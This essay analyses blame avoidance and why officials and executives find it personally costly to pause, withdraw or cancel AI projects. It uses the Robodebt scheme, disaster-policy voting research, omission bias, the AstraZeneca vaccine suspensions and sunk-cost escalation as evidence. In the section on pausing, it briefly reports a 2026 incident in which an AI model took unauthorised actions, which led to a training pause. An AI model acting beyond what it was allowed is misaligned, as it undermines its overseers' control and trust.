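# Blame avoidance and the political feasibility of halting or reversing AI projects

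## What is blame avoidance, and what does it mean to halt an AI project?

Blame avoidance is what people in authority do, before or after a loss, to escape or reduce blame for it. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mainly in governments that cut benefits or mishandled public services. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a minister, official, chief executive or board may have good reason to stop an AI project and still expect to suffer personally for doing so.

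Stuart Robert, an Australian minister, was in roughly that position in 2019. His department ran Robodebt, an automated scheme much simpler than present-day AI. It spread people's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights, compared that average with the income they had reported while on welfare, and demanded repayment if they seemed to have been overpaid. Renée Leon, the department's most senior civil servant, had received advice in February that the scheme was probably illegal. She later told a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, that she briefed Robert twice after his appointment in May and suggested an apology. According to The New Daily (2023), she recalled him answering, "We absolutely will not be doing that. We will double down."

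Robert denied the remark. Riotact reported him as saying that he had private doubts but defended the scheme in interviews because a cabinet minister cannot choose which government policies to agree with. He also said that he was the minister who insisted on getting advice to stop it. In either version, he had grounds for ending the scheme but would have faced consequences for saying so publicly. InQueensland's *‘Reward and punishment’ public service culture under Morrison government* (2023) reports that Leon described a culture that could also have kept senior officers quiet, and that she said she did not leave the public service by choice.

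The case for stopping Robodebt was good, as the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in a passage that the prime minister quoted when the government released the findings (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission also rejected Robert's account of how promptly he had acted, and found that Leon took the first steps to end the scheme. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced Robert's, read that finding out to reporters (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

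### Pause, withdrawal and cancellation

Reversal covers three ways of halting an AI project. One is a pause, a temporary stop or delay in training, release or use that can later be lifted. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a pause at the start of September 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job.

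Withdrawal means taking a system already in use out of service, or restoring its earlier version. It can apply to only some users. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Cancellation ends a project or programme with no plan to resume it, as happened with Robodebt. A single project can go through all three, and each step is harder to present as routine care than the one before. An executive who orders a pause can still say that the project is sound and needs more time, but cancelling it comes close to admitting that somebody should not have started it or should have ended it sooner.

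The power to order a reversal varies with the constitution of the country and the charter of the company, but the usual holders are these:

| Reversal | In a government | In a company |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The head of the agency that runs the system, or the minister; a court or regulator, for a limited time | The head of research or product within their own remit; the chief executive; the board |
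| Withdrawal | The minister or agency head; a court that finds the system unlawful | The chief executive or head of product; a government with legal power over the product |
| Cancellation | The minister or the cabinet; the legislature, by refusing money | The chief executive, usually with the board's consent; a controlling owner |

An official with the formal power to halt a project may not use it. Robert outranked Leon and could have ended Robodebt far more easily than she could, but he considered himself bound by a collective cabinet decision. Officials also need to know what is wrong with a project before they can order a stop. Leon became secretary in October 2017, two years into the scheme, and her introductory briefing contained no mention of a problem with it, according to InDaily's *Minister vowed to ‘double down’ on illegal robodebt* (2023).

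### Weaver's theory of blame avoidance

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver gave the classic account of why officeholders behave this way in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that politicians want above all to avoid blame for unpopular actions, with claiming credit for popular ones second. This is because voters have a negativity bias, meaning that they respond more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains of the same size. A politician who helps one group and hurts another equally can therefore expect to lose more support than they gain. Politicians also have to avoid blame before they can pursue other aims, since a politician who loses office can pursue very little else.

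This bias can make a justified reversal politically unattractive. As a hypothetical example, suppose that withdrawing a faulty system would spare the public 80 units of harm but impose losses of 50 on suppliers, staff and satisfied users, for a net benefit of 30. If the public treats the avoided harm as a gain and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the politician's score is 80 minus 100, or minus 20. In general, if G is the gain, L the loss and λ the weight on losses relative to gains, stopping is right when G is greater than L but benefits the politician only when G is greater than λL. Justified reversals with gains between L and λL will therefore tend not to happen.

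Negativity bias can also push towards stopping a project, depending on how people see the harm. If the victims of a bad system are visible and angry, people count the harm as a loss in its own right. The pressure to stop can then be excessive, and a single frightening error may lead a minister to withdraw a system that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. Whether the bias favours continuing or stopping therefore depends on which losses people notice and whom they hold responsible for them.

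Weaver's claim has held up well enough to shape a whole field, but it is less firmly established than its fame suggests. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, observes that analysts constantly invoke the two motives while the concepts themselves remain poorly understood. Politicians also still seek credit. After the royal commission reported, Shorten told parliament that two former ministers, Robert among them, had each claimed to be the one who stopped Robodebt (Department of Social Services' *Question Time*). Shorten was attacking opponents, but if he described them fairly, a reversal that looked like a liability in 2019 had become something to take credit for a few years later. Avoiding blame does not always help politicians, either. In the survey experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected executives who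 accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it.

Weaver wrote about politicians and voters, whereas the chief executive of an AI company answers to a board, investors, customers and staff. It is reasonable to infer that these people weigh losses as voters do, but nobody appears to have tested the theory directly on a pause at a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

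### The eight strategies

Weaver listed eight ways politicians try to avoid blame. He took his evidence from American domestic policy, so the AI examples below are illustrations, not his findings.

1. Limit the agenda: keep a costly choice from coming up at all. A minister who never asks for a legal opinion on an automated system never has to act on a bad one.
2. Redefine the issue: find a new option that spreads the loss out or makes it hard to see. An agency that wants to be rid of a faulty fraud detector phases it out over two years and calls the process modernisation.
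3. Throw good money after bad: spend whatever it takes to keep constituents from feeling a loss, and so prevent or delay their complaints. A government extends a failing AI contract because the supplier employs 400 people in a closely fought district.
4. Pass the buck: make somebody else take the painful decision. A chief executive asks a regulator to rule on whether a model may stay on sale.
5. Find a scapegoat: blame another person or body for the loss. The minister points at the software vendor, or at the minister who signed the contract.
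6. Jump on the bandwagon: desert a position once it becomes unpopular and back the popular alternative. A councillor who voted to buy facial recognition cameras votes to ban them after a wrongful arrest.
7. Circle the wagons: spread the blame over so many policymakers that none of them stands alone. Robert's statement that he took responsibility "as part of cabinet solidarity" has this effect, whatever he intended by it.
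8. "Stop me before I kill again": tie one's own hands, so as not to face a tempting choice that would win credit but make bad policy. In 1972 the US Congress linked Social Security pensions to consumer prices, and so gave up regular chances to vote for popular increases. An AI developer does something similar if it fixes a trigger, a test result at which training must stop, before anyone knows which model will reach it.

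The last of these is the oddest, because the politician gives up discretion, which is valuable. Weaver regarded this surrender as one of the important effects of blame avoidance on policy. It also appeals to anyone who wants reversals to be possible. Rules set in advance raise questions about whether they are credible and whether politicians can escape them, which need separate treatment.

The eight strategies affect a reversal in different ways. Limiting the agenda tends to keep a project alive by suppressing the question of whether to stop it, and throwing good money after bad tends to do so by paying off the people who would lose from a stop. Redefining the issue can let a decision maker stop quietly, though usually late. Passing the buck, circling the wagons and tying one's own hands can all make a timely stop easier, since they move or share the blame for ordering it. They work equally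 well for a decision to carry on, because a board can spread responsibility for a reckless launch across ten directors just as it can for a cancellation. Jumping on the bandwagon is the most likely to cause a needless reversal, because the politician is following opinion and may never look at how the system performs.

### Changing the story, the responsibility or the policy

In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorted blame-avoidance strategies into three broader groups. Presentational strategies change the story, as when an agency head argues that an error was trivial or announces a system's withdrawal on a day crowded with other news. Agency strategies change who is responsible, for instance by placing the system with a contractor or an arm's-length body. Policy strategies change what the organisation does, including its operating routines,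 so that less can go wrong or fewer decisions rest on one person's judgement. Requiring a caseworker to confirm every automated debt notice is a policy strategy in this sense, and so is deciding never to automate debt notices.

Weaver's strategies fit only roughly into Hood's groups. Scapegoating is mostly presentation, passing the buck and circling the wagons concern responsibility, and "stop me before I kill again", in which policymakers limit their own discretion, concerns policy. Hood's grouping is more useful for judging an AI project because it directs attention to things an outsider can inspect, such as press statements, contracts and operating procedures.

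Hood also thought blame could do some good. The fear of it can help to establish who is responsible, and an official who expects to answer for a system has a motive to test it. The harm comes when everyone escapes blame and the public is left with procedures under which nobody is responsible for anything. Hood did not claim that blame explains everything. The LSE (London School of Economics) blog's review of the book notes his view that politicians and senior managers also seek credit.

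### Before the event and after it

Later work divides blame avoidance by timing. Anticipatory blame avoidance takes place before anything has gone publicly wrong. It aims to keep a potentially damaging event off the political agenda and to prepare a defence in case it gets there. Reactive blame avoidance begins once the event is public and opponents are looking for someone to blame.

A decision maker's risk of personal harm is the probability that a problem becomes a public scandal (p) multiplied by the probability that such a scandal seriously harms the decision maker, for example through the loss of a job or reputation (q). If p is 0.4 and q is 0.5, the risk is 0.2, and halving either number halves it. Changing policy quietly mainly lowers p, while delegating a decision in advance mainly lowers q because the decision maker can blame somebody else.

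Before the event, officeholders can still redesign a policy or hand it to another body if they know where the danger lies and have the formal authority to act. Afterward, a sudden transfer of responsibility convinces hardly anyone, and they are mostly left with argument, apology, an inquiry or the dismissal of a subordinate. Popularity and a party leader's backing matter a great deal at that point. Preparing in advance also has a drawback, because a minister who has handed a project to an independent agency cannot easily take credit if it succeeds.

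Decision makers can often choose when to reverse a project, which they can't do with an accident. Political scientist Markus Hinterleitner's *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* contrasts sudden controversies with planned decisions to impose losses, which leaders can time and present so as to attract less blame. Anthropic was in both situations in 2026. Its summer pause followed incidents. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident lay behind the delay. The passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) presents the delay as a higher standard that the company set for itself, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a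 few months apart. An executive can present a delay that way much more easily before an accident than after one. None of this establishes that fear of blame drove either decision.

### Sunk cost, escalation and political feasibility

A sunk cost is money, time or reputation that has already been spent and cannot be recovered. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. Experiments on the effect go back to the 1970s. Weaver's "throw good money after bad" strategy looks the same from outside, but the politician using it spends to spare constituents a loss they have not yet felt. A minister may have both motives at once.

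Stopping a project is politically feasible for those with the authority to do so if they could also keep their office, their standing and their goals. They might lose one of these and keep another. Leon lost her post but was vice-chancellor of a university by the time she testified in early 2023. A chief executive might keep the job after a cancellation but find that the board will not approve another safety measure for two years, which would defeat the goal that the cancellation served. Expectations matter as much as actual consequences, because a minister who wrongly believes that a reversal would end her career will still avoid it.

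Arguments about pausing AI often use "feasible" in another sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise about safety. His argument is mostly a judgement about what a general halt would achieve. Jack Clark, also of Anthropic, was talking about the lack of a mechanism for slowing down when he compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is more relevant to the personal and commercial consequences of slowing down. It argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing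 commercial advantage". The phrase implies that a company that slowed down alone might have to sacrifice that advantage, and its chief executive would then have to explain the sacrifice to investors.

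## Why can stopping cost a decision maker more than continuing?

A decision maker can lose more by stopping an AI project than by continuing it, even when stopping is better for everyone else. A chief executive who pauses a training run has to explain a loss that investors can already measure, while nobody can be sure that the pause prevented an accident. If the run continues, any accident lies in the future, and much of the blame for it may fall on engineers, suppliers or a successor.

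### A simple comparison

A small model with invented numbers makes the problem easier to see. It is only an illustration and does not come from the research on blame avoidance. Let C be the cost of stopping a project, D the damage if the project goes wrong, and p the probability that it goes wrong if nobody stops it. Assume that stopping removes the danger completely. Society should then stop the project when

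C < p × D.

The decision maker feels only part of each loss. Let s be the share of blame for the cost of stopping that reaches this person, and a the share of blame for the damage. Stopping is the safer choice for the decision maker when

s × C < p × a × D.

Suppose that C is 100, D is 2,000 and p is 0.1. The expected damage is 200, twice the cost of stopping, so the project should stop. Suppose also that s is 0.9, because the decision maker's signature is on the order, and that a is 0.3, because many other people had a hand in the project. Stopping now costs the decision maker 90 and continuing costs 60. A change in any one of s, a or C can reverse the choice:

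| Situation | Blame for stopping (s × C) | Expected blame for continuing (p × a × D) | Safer choice for the decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 90 | 60 | Continue |
| s falls to 0.5 | 50 | 60 | Stop |
| a rises to 0.5 | 90 | 100 | Stop |
| C falls to 60 | 54 | 60 | Stop |

The share s might fall if a whole board votes for the stop, and a might rise if a written record shows who chose to continue. Both changes only shift blame between people. Lowering C, for instance by keeping an older system ready to take over, reduces the loss from the stop itself.

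The second condition is equivalent to p × D > (s/a) × C. With the starting values, s/a is 3, so stopping benefits the decision maker only when the expected damage exceeds 300, although it benefits society at anything above 100. In terms of probability, the project should stop once the risk of failure passes 5%, but the decision maker has a personal reason to wait until it passes 15%. The two thresholds are the same when s equals a. If s were far below a, the decision maker would have a personal reason to stop projects that ought to continue.

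The formula has no term for credit, although a launch can make a career and a well-judged stop can earn a reputation for prudence. *On credit and blame* argues that seeking credit and avoiding blame both belong to the larger question of how public actions gain legitimacy, and that scholars too often treat them only as officials' calculations of personal risk. The formula also omits conscience, which leads some people to stop a harmful project whatever the consequences for themselves, and the law, which can require a stop or expose a blamed decision maker to prosecution. Career timing matters too, because the consequences of stopping are immediate, while the damage from continuing may take years to appear. If there is an even chance that the decision maker will leave before anything goes wrong and escape all blame, the effective value of a falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the expected blame for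 continuing drops from 60 to 30.

### What voters reward in disaster policy

No study has measured s and a for a halted AI project. The nearest large body of evidence concerns natural disasters, where governments can spend beforehand to limit the damage or afterwards to help the victims. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined how the vote for the president's party changed within about 3,100 US counties as federal disaster spending there changed, using the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for national swings, recent disaster damage and the party's previous result.

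Voters rewarded relief spending. A rise from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. Preparedness spending, on such things as flood control and emergency training, had no statistically significant effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief but only $195 million on preparedness.

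In the same data, voters may have been responding to money they received themselves rather than showing indifference to prevention. They rewarded only the relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Relief spent on shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no measurable support, and most preparedness spending also went on shared goods. This is still bad news for anyone who orders a pause, because the safety that a pause brings is a shared good as well.

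Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, disputed that voters undervalue prevention at all. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. People may be more far-sighted in a survey than at the polls, so the researchers also looked for state referendums devoted to disaster prevention. They found 11 that legislatures had put to voters at general elections, and 82% of them passed, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period.

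The two studies can both be right. Survey respondents read what each governor had done, whereas voters in a real election may never hear about a strengthened levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of information explains why prevention wins so few votes. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this will see little point in publicising prevention, so voters will continue to hear little about it.

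These findings may not carry over fully to AI. Preparedness programmes cost taxpayers money but seldom take away something people already use. Pausing or withdrawing an AI system can, so it is probably harder to defend than building a levee. But if Gilens and colleagues are right, a decision maker who can show people the danger has a better chance of surviving politically after stopping a project than the election results alone would suggest.

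### Why prevented harm is hard to see

Decision makers who stop a dangerous project will struggle to show people the danger, because the accident that would have demonstrated it never happens. Suppose that ten decision makers each face a project like the one in the example above, with a 10% risk of failure, and all ten stop their projects. Together they impose costs of 1,000. On average, one of the ten projects would have gone wrong and done damage of 2,000, so the stops are worthwhile as a group. Afterwards, all ten cases look the same because each project was halted and no accident occurred. Nobody can tell which stop prevented the damage, and a critic who calls any particular stop needless will be right nine times out of ten. If all ten had continued, nine would probably have looked sensible and one would have had to explain a disaster.

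Healy and Malhotra offer this as one possible reason for their result. A family that receives a relief payment knows what it is worth, but to value new defences that kept its house from flooding, it would have to imagine the flood that would have happened without them. Few voters have any reason to do that.

How hard it is to justify stopping an AI project should depend on whether the system is already in use. An agency that withdraws a working system may have records of its errors and can compare them with what happens afterwards. A developer that pauses training has no such records because the model does not yet exist. It may have test results from earlier models or reports of incidents, as Anthropic had before its summer pause in 2026, but these show only that harm was possible. If a competitor trains a similar model and nothing bad happens, many people will conclude that the pause was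 a mistake, even if the competitor was just lucky.

### Acts and omissions

People also tend to judge harm caused by action more severely than the same harm caused by inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the standard vaccination test of this bias, devised by Ritov and Baron. Participants imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children and a vaccine that prevents the disease but can itself kill. Many refuse the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease.

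Critics objected that vaccination is too morally complicated to support a general claim. They also suspected that the effect depended on showing the same person both the act and the omission, which invites a comparison. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) addressed both points in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* by repeating an older experiment about everyday situations. They showed each of 313 American participants only one version of each story. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Participants judged the harmful act more immoral than the harmful silence, by a little under half a standard deviation, and held the person more responsible for acting than for staying silent.

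The wider evidence also supports this effect, but not especially firmly. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, put the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. According to *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, the main explanation is that people see someone who acts as more of a cause of the harm than someone who fails to act.

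In a running AI project, omission bias should raise s and lower a, because stopping is an act that can be traced to a particular person and date, while continuing often requires no decision. Before a launch the reverse is true, because releasing the model is the act and holding it back is the omission. If the laboratory findings carry over, a chief executive should find it easier to delay a new model than to withdraw an equally dangerous one that customers already use.

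There is good evidence that omission bias does not always apply to how people judge public officials. Olsen's *Responding to problems* reports two experiments in which a nationally representative sample of 2,007 Danes rated policymakers who acted or failed to act on a problem. Respondents preferred those who acted, whether or not the action worked. These experiments are closer to a minister's situation than a scenario set in a tennis club, and they suggest that quietly continuing a project is safe only while the public sees no problem. Once a problem is in the news, doing nothing starts to look negligent, and stopping the project is one of the quickest ways to be seen to act.

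### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In March 2021 many European countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots in people who had recently received it. The European Union's medicines regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), considered that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. By 10 March it knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) reports that the EMA found this rate no higher than in the general population, and that the World Health Organization recommended continuing to use the vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU member states had suspended it anyway, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*.

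On 15 March 2021, Italy's national medicines regulator, AIFA (2021), announced a temporary, precautionary ban on the AstraZeneca vaccine and said that it was acting in line with other European countries. The health minister had just held talks with his counterparts in Germany, France and Spain, according to The Local's *Italy suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clot concerns* (2021). The next day Reuters quoted AIFA's director general, Nicola Magrini, as calling the choice "a political one". He said that the vaccine was safe and that Italy had suspended it because Germany, France and others preferred to interrupt vaccinations while they carried out checks.

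On 18 March the EMA's safety committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. About 20 million people in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area had received it, and the committee had reviewed 25 cases of two rare clotting disorders, according to the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). The committee considered a causal link possible but unproven. Most of the countries that had suspended the vaccine resumed using it within about a week.

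Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, made a rough estimate of how many deaths halting vaccinations would cause and prevent in France and Italy. They simulated the epidemic over 500 days with and without 100,000 injections a day. Halting the injections completely led to about 9,000 additional deaths from COVID-19 in Italy and 1,200 in France, with a margin of about a third either way. To estimate deaths from clots, they assumed six cases per million injections and treated every case as fatal, which gave at most 300 deaths in France and a similar number in Italy. The actual suspensions did far less harm than a complete halt would have, because they were short and because other vaccines, which the model ignored, remained available. Still, the estimate suggests that a long suspension would have killed more people than it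 saved.

The worry about clots did have some basis, however. The EMA later reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people and found a possible link to the vaccine. A briefing to the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, Europaudvalget's *Orienteringsbrev vedr. Covid-19-vaccinen fra AstraZeneca*, reports these findings and the agency's view that the benefits still outweighed the risks. From April, 12 of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly studied restricted the vaccine's use in younger people. Denmark and Norway never resumed it and turned to other vaccines, and having those alternatives must have made stopping easier. A brief pause to investigate was therefore easier to justify than the first regulatory statements implied, though the EMA never advised a general halt.

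Blame helps to explain why so many governments suspended a COVID-19 vaccine. When someone died of a clot after vaccination, the death could be traced to a particular injection and the person who gave it. Faranda and colleagues note that Italian health workers were under investigation for manslaughter after such deaths. If someone caught COVID-19 because their appointment had moved by a week, probably neither they nor the newspapers would ever know that the delay was the cause. Each new suspension also made continuing riskier for the remaining governments, since a minister whose country carried on alone would have to explain why if someone died. Omission bias favoured suspension too, because people tend to judge harm from giving an injection more harshly than harm from withholding one.

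In the terms of the earlier comparison, s was low and a was high. Suppose that C is still 100 and D still 2,000, but that p is only 0.02, s is 0.2 and a is 0.8. The expected damage is 40, which is less than C, so the project should continue. But the decision maker faces blame of 20 for stopping and an expected 32 for continuing, and so has a personal reason to stop. It is less certain whether ministers reasoned this way. Magrini's remark shows that a senior regulator saw politics in the decision, but the governments described it as a precaution, and some of them may have feared that continuing would damage public confidence.

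Many experts feared that the suspensions would damage confidence instead. Jain and Lorgelly compared vaccine uptake in 19 countries that paused with uptake in 9 that did not, before and after the pause. Uptake of a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52% lower in the countries that paused, a difference well within the range of chance. The comparison may understate the effect, because people in the other nine countries also heard about the suspensions. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, avoided this problem by tracking weekly answers to a survey of more than 35,000 people across the EU. The proportion who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, but most of the effect soon faded. People with little trust in science accounted for most of the rise.

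Dutch surveys before and after the pause gave a similar result. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change in people's intention to get vaccinated, but trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Together, the studies suggest that a short suspension with a clear reason and a quick review did little lasting harm to vaccination. They did not measure what happened to the ministers who ordered the suspension, so they cannot show whether stopping was the safer choice for those ministers.

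The wish to avoid blame can explain both the seemingly hasty vaccine suspensions and the neglect of disaster preparedness. It leads decision makers to favour the option whose losses are harder to see and to trace to a particular person. For an AI system that people use every day, that will often mean continuing, because staff and customers notice at once when it disappears, though one identifiable victim can lead decision makers to stop it instead.

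## How do past investments keep a failing project going?

Money already spent on a project can make it harder to stop, even though no later decision will bring the money back. Suppose a frontier developer has spent $400 million on a training run and needs another $100 million to finish it. If the finished model would be worth $60 million, after subtracting the harm it is expected to do, finishing would lose $40 million and the developer should stop. If the model would be worth $150 million, finishing would gain $50 million and the developer should continue. The $400 million should not affect the decision in either case, because it is gone whether or not the developer finishes.

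Escalation of commitment occurs when the developer finishes the $60 million model because it has already spent $400 million. Four explanations are most relevant to AI projects: people want to justify their earlier decisions, take risks to escape a loss, like to finish what is nearly done, and fear for their reputations. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory exercises. Meyer (2012) points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that psychologists usually give participants a short written account of a simple project at a single moment, whereas real projects go wrong over months or years.

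### Justifying an earlier decision

In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) gave 240 students at the University of Illinois an imaginary company with two divisions. Some students decided which division should receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already decided. All then read five years of results, which showed the chosen division either recovering or declining further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the chosen division more if they had chosen it themselves. They also gave it more after bad results than after good ones, and those responsible for a failed choice gave the most. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that investing more let students go on believing they had chosen well.

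Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran almost the same experiment with 400 people recruited online. On average, participants gave these amounts to the division that had received the first investment:

| Results of the first investment | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
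| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

Responsibility again increased commitment, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But bad results now reduced commitment, and people responsible for a failure no longer invested unusually large amounts. They gave the failing division less than half of the $20 million, though they were slower to move money away from it than people who had not chosen it.

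Other tests have given the theory less support. Białek and colleagues tried to replicate Staw's paper in 2021 and failed; their 365 participants simply put more money into more promising projects. Dhanda and colleagues asked 568 Americans to imagine a $10 bet on whether a bus would come soon, and could not confirm an earlier finding that people are more reluctant to give up such a bet if they made it themselves.

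According to Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, Sleesman and colleagues found in a 2012 meta-analysis that people escalate their commitment slightly more when they preferred the original option, but not by enough to account for the effect of responsibility. Oddly, people escalated no more in studies where they made the first decision themselves than in studies that assigned it to them.

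Doerflinger and colleagues then tested the effect of responsibility with real money, using a card game based on poker. Participants could pay to reveal another card or quit the round, and sometimes a computer had placed the earlier bets for them. In all three experiments, they were more likely to continue after their own bets. In two of the experiments, this was true even when they knew that the computer had made the best possible first decision. They kept bad hands too long after their own bets and gave up good hands too early after the computer's. The evidence is mixed, because another real-money study they cite found no effect of responsibility. If their result carries over to companies, a new chief executive will find it easier to cancel a predecessor's training run, even one that deserves to be finished.

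### Escaping a loss

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied how money already spent affects behavior. They randomly charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets at a university theatre the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. During the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference disappeared in the second half. The sample was small, with 54 people after exclusions, but they were real customers deciding whether to use their tickets.

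The best-known question in "The Psychology of Sunk Cost" concerns an airline that has completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar cannot detect. A rival then starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish the plane. In another version, the airline has spent nothing and an employee proposes building the plane for $1 million. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

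Arkes and Blumer thought that people persist because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the earlier money. Politicians openly argue that stopping a project wastes what has been spent on it. In 1981, when the US Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton called ending a project with $1.1 billion already invested "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars."

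Loss framing gives a more precise explanation of why people continue failing projects. In prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that losing x million dollars feels as bad as the square root of x. A training run has already used $400 million and needs another $100 million to finish. Finishing it offers a 15% chance of a model worth $500 million, which would recover everything, and an 85% chance of a worthless one. The model's expected worth is therefore $75 million, less than the $100 million needed to finish it. But stopping means accepting a loss of $400 million, which feels like 20, while an 85% chance of losing $500 million feels like 0.85 × 22.4, or about 19. Continuing feels slightly better, so the decision maker continues.

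A newcomer given the same facts would not feel $400 million behind. Counting from today, the newcomer would see an 85% chance of losing $100 million and a 15% chance of gaining $400 million. If gains follow the same square-root rule, that feels like −8.5 + 3 = −5.5, so the newcomer stops the project.

Doerflinger and colleagues found some support for this in their card game. Some players started with nothing and won points, while others started with 27,000 points and lost them, although both groups could earn the same amounts. Those who saw the outcomes as losses were more likely to keep betting. This did not reduce their earnings overall, because they stayed in with good hands as well as bad ones.

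Past spending may also distort people's forecasts. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those told that their airline had already invested in it gave an average of 41%, compared with 34% for the others. At an AI company, the people who have spent $400 million on a model may also be estimating whether it is worth $60 million or $150 million.

### Finishing what is nearly done

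The plane experiment cannot fully separate the effect of sunk cost from the effect of being close to finished. Both versions of the story required another $1 million, so the students had no financial reason to treat them differently. But one plane was 90% finished and the other was only a suggestion, so some students may have disliked leaving a job nearly done.

A nearly finished project does have a real advantage, because little remains to be paid. The training-run calculation already includes this by counting only the last $100 million. A manager who argues for continuing because the run is cheap to finish and also because it is 80% complete is counting the same advantage twice. The 80% is also a share of the budget, and spending it may not have produced 80% of a useful model.

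Politicians can come to see a construction project as too far along to stop. Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2023), in *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard*, recount how Amsterdam suspended work on its North-South metro line after leaks into the excavation and large cost overruns. Politicians debated abandoning the line but decided they were too deep into the project to stop. Supporters can create this situation on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop the industry once it had "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground."

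### Reputation and blame

Concern for reputation is the most direct link between escalation and blame avoidance. When the developer decides whether to finish its training run, the $400 million is already spent, but no one has yet been blamed for losing it. While the run continues, the chief executive can describe the money as an investment. Cancelling the run makes it a loss with a specific date, linked to whoever signed the decision.

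The earlier comparison of blame can include this effect. In its starting values, the decision maker faced blame of 90 for stopping and expected blame of 60 for continuing. Suppose the project has used up 400 in the same units, and critics will hold the decision maker responsible for a tenth of that if the project ends. Blame for stopping then rises by 40, to 130. Past spending is irrelevant to whether the project should continue, but it gives the decision maker another personal reason to continue it.

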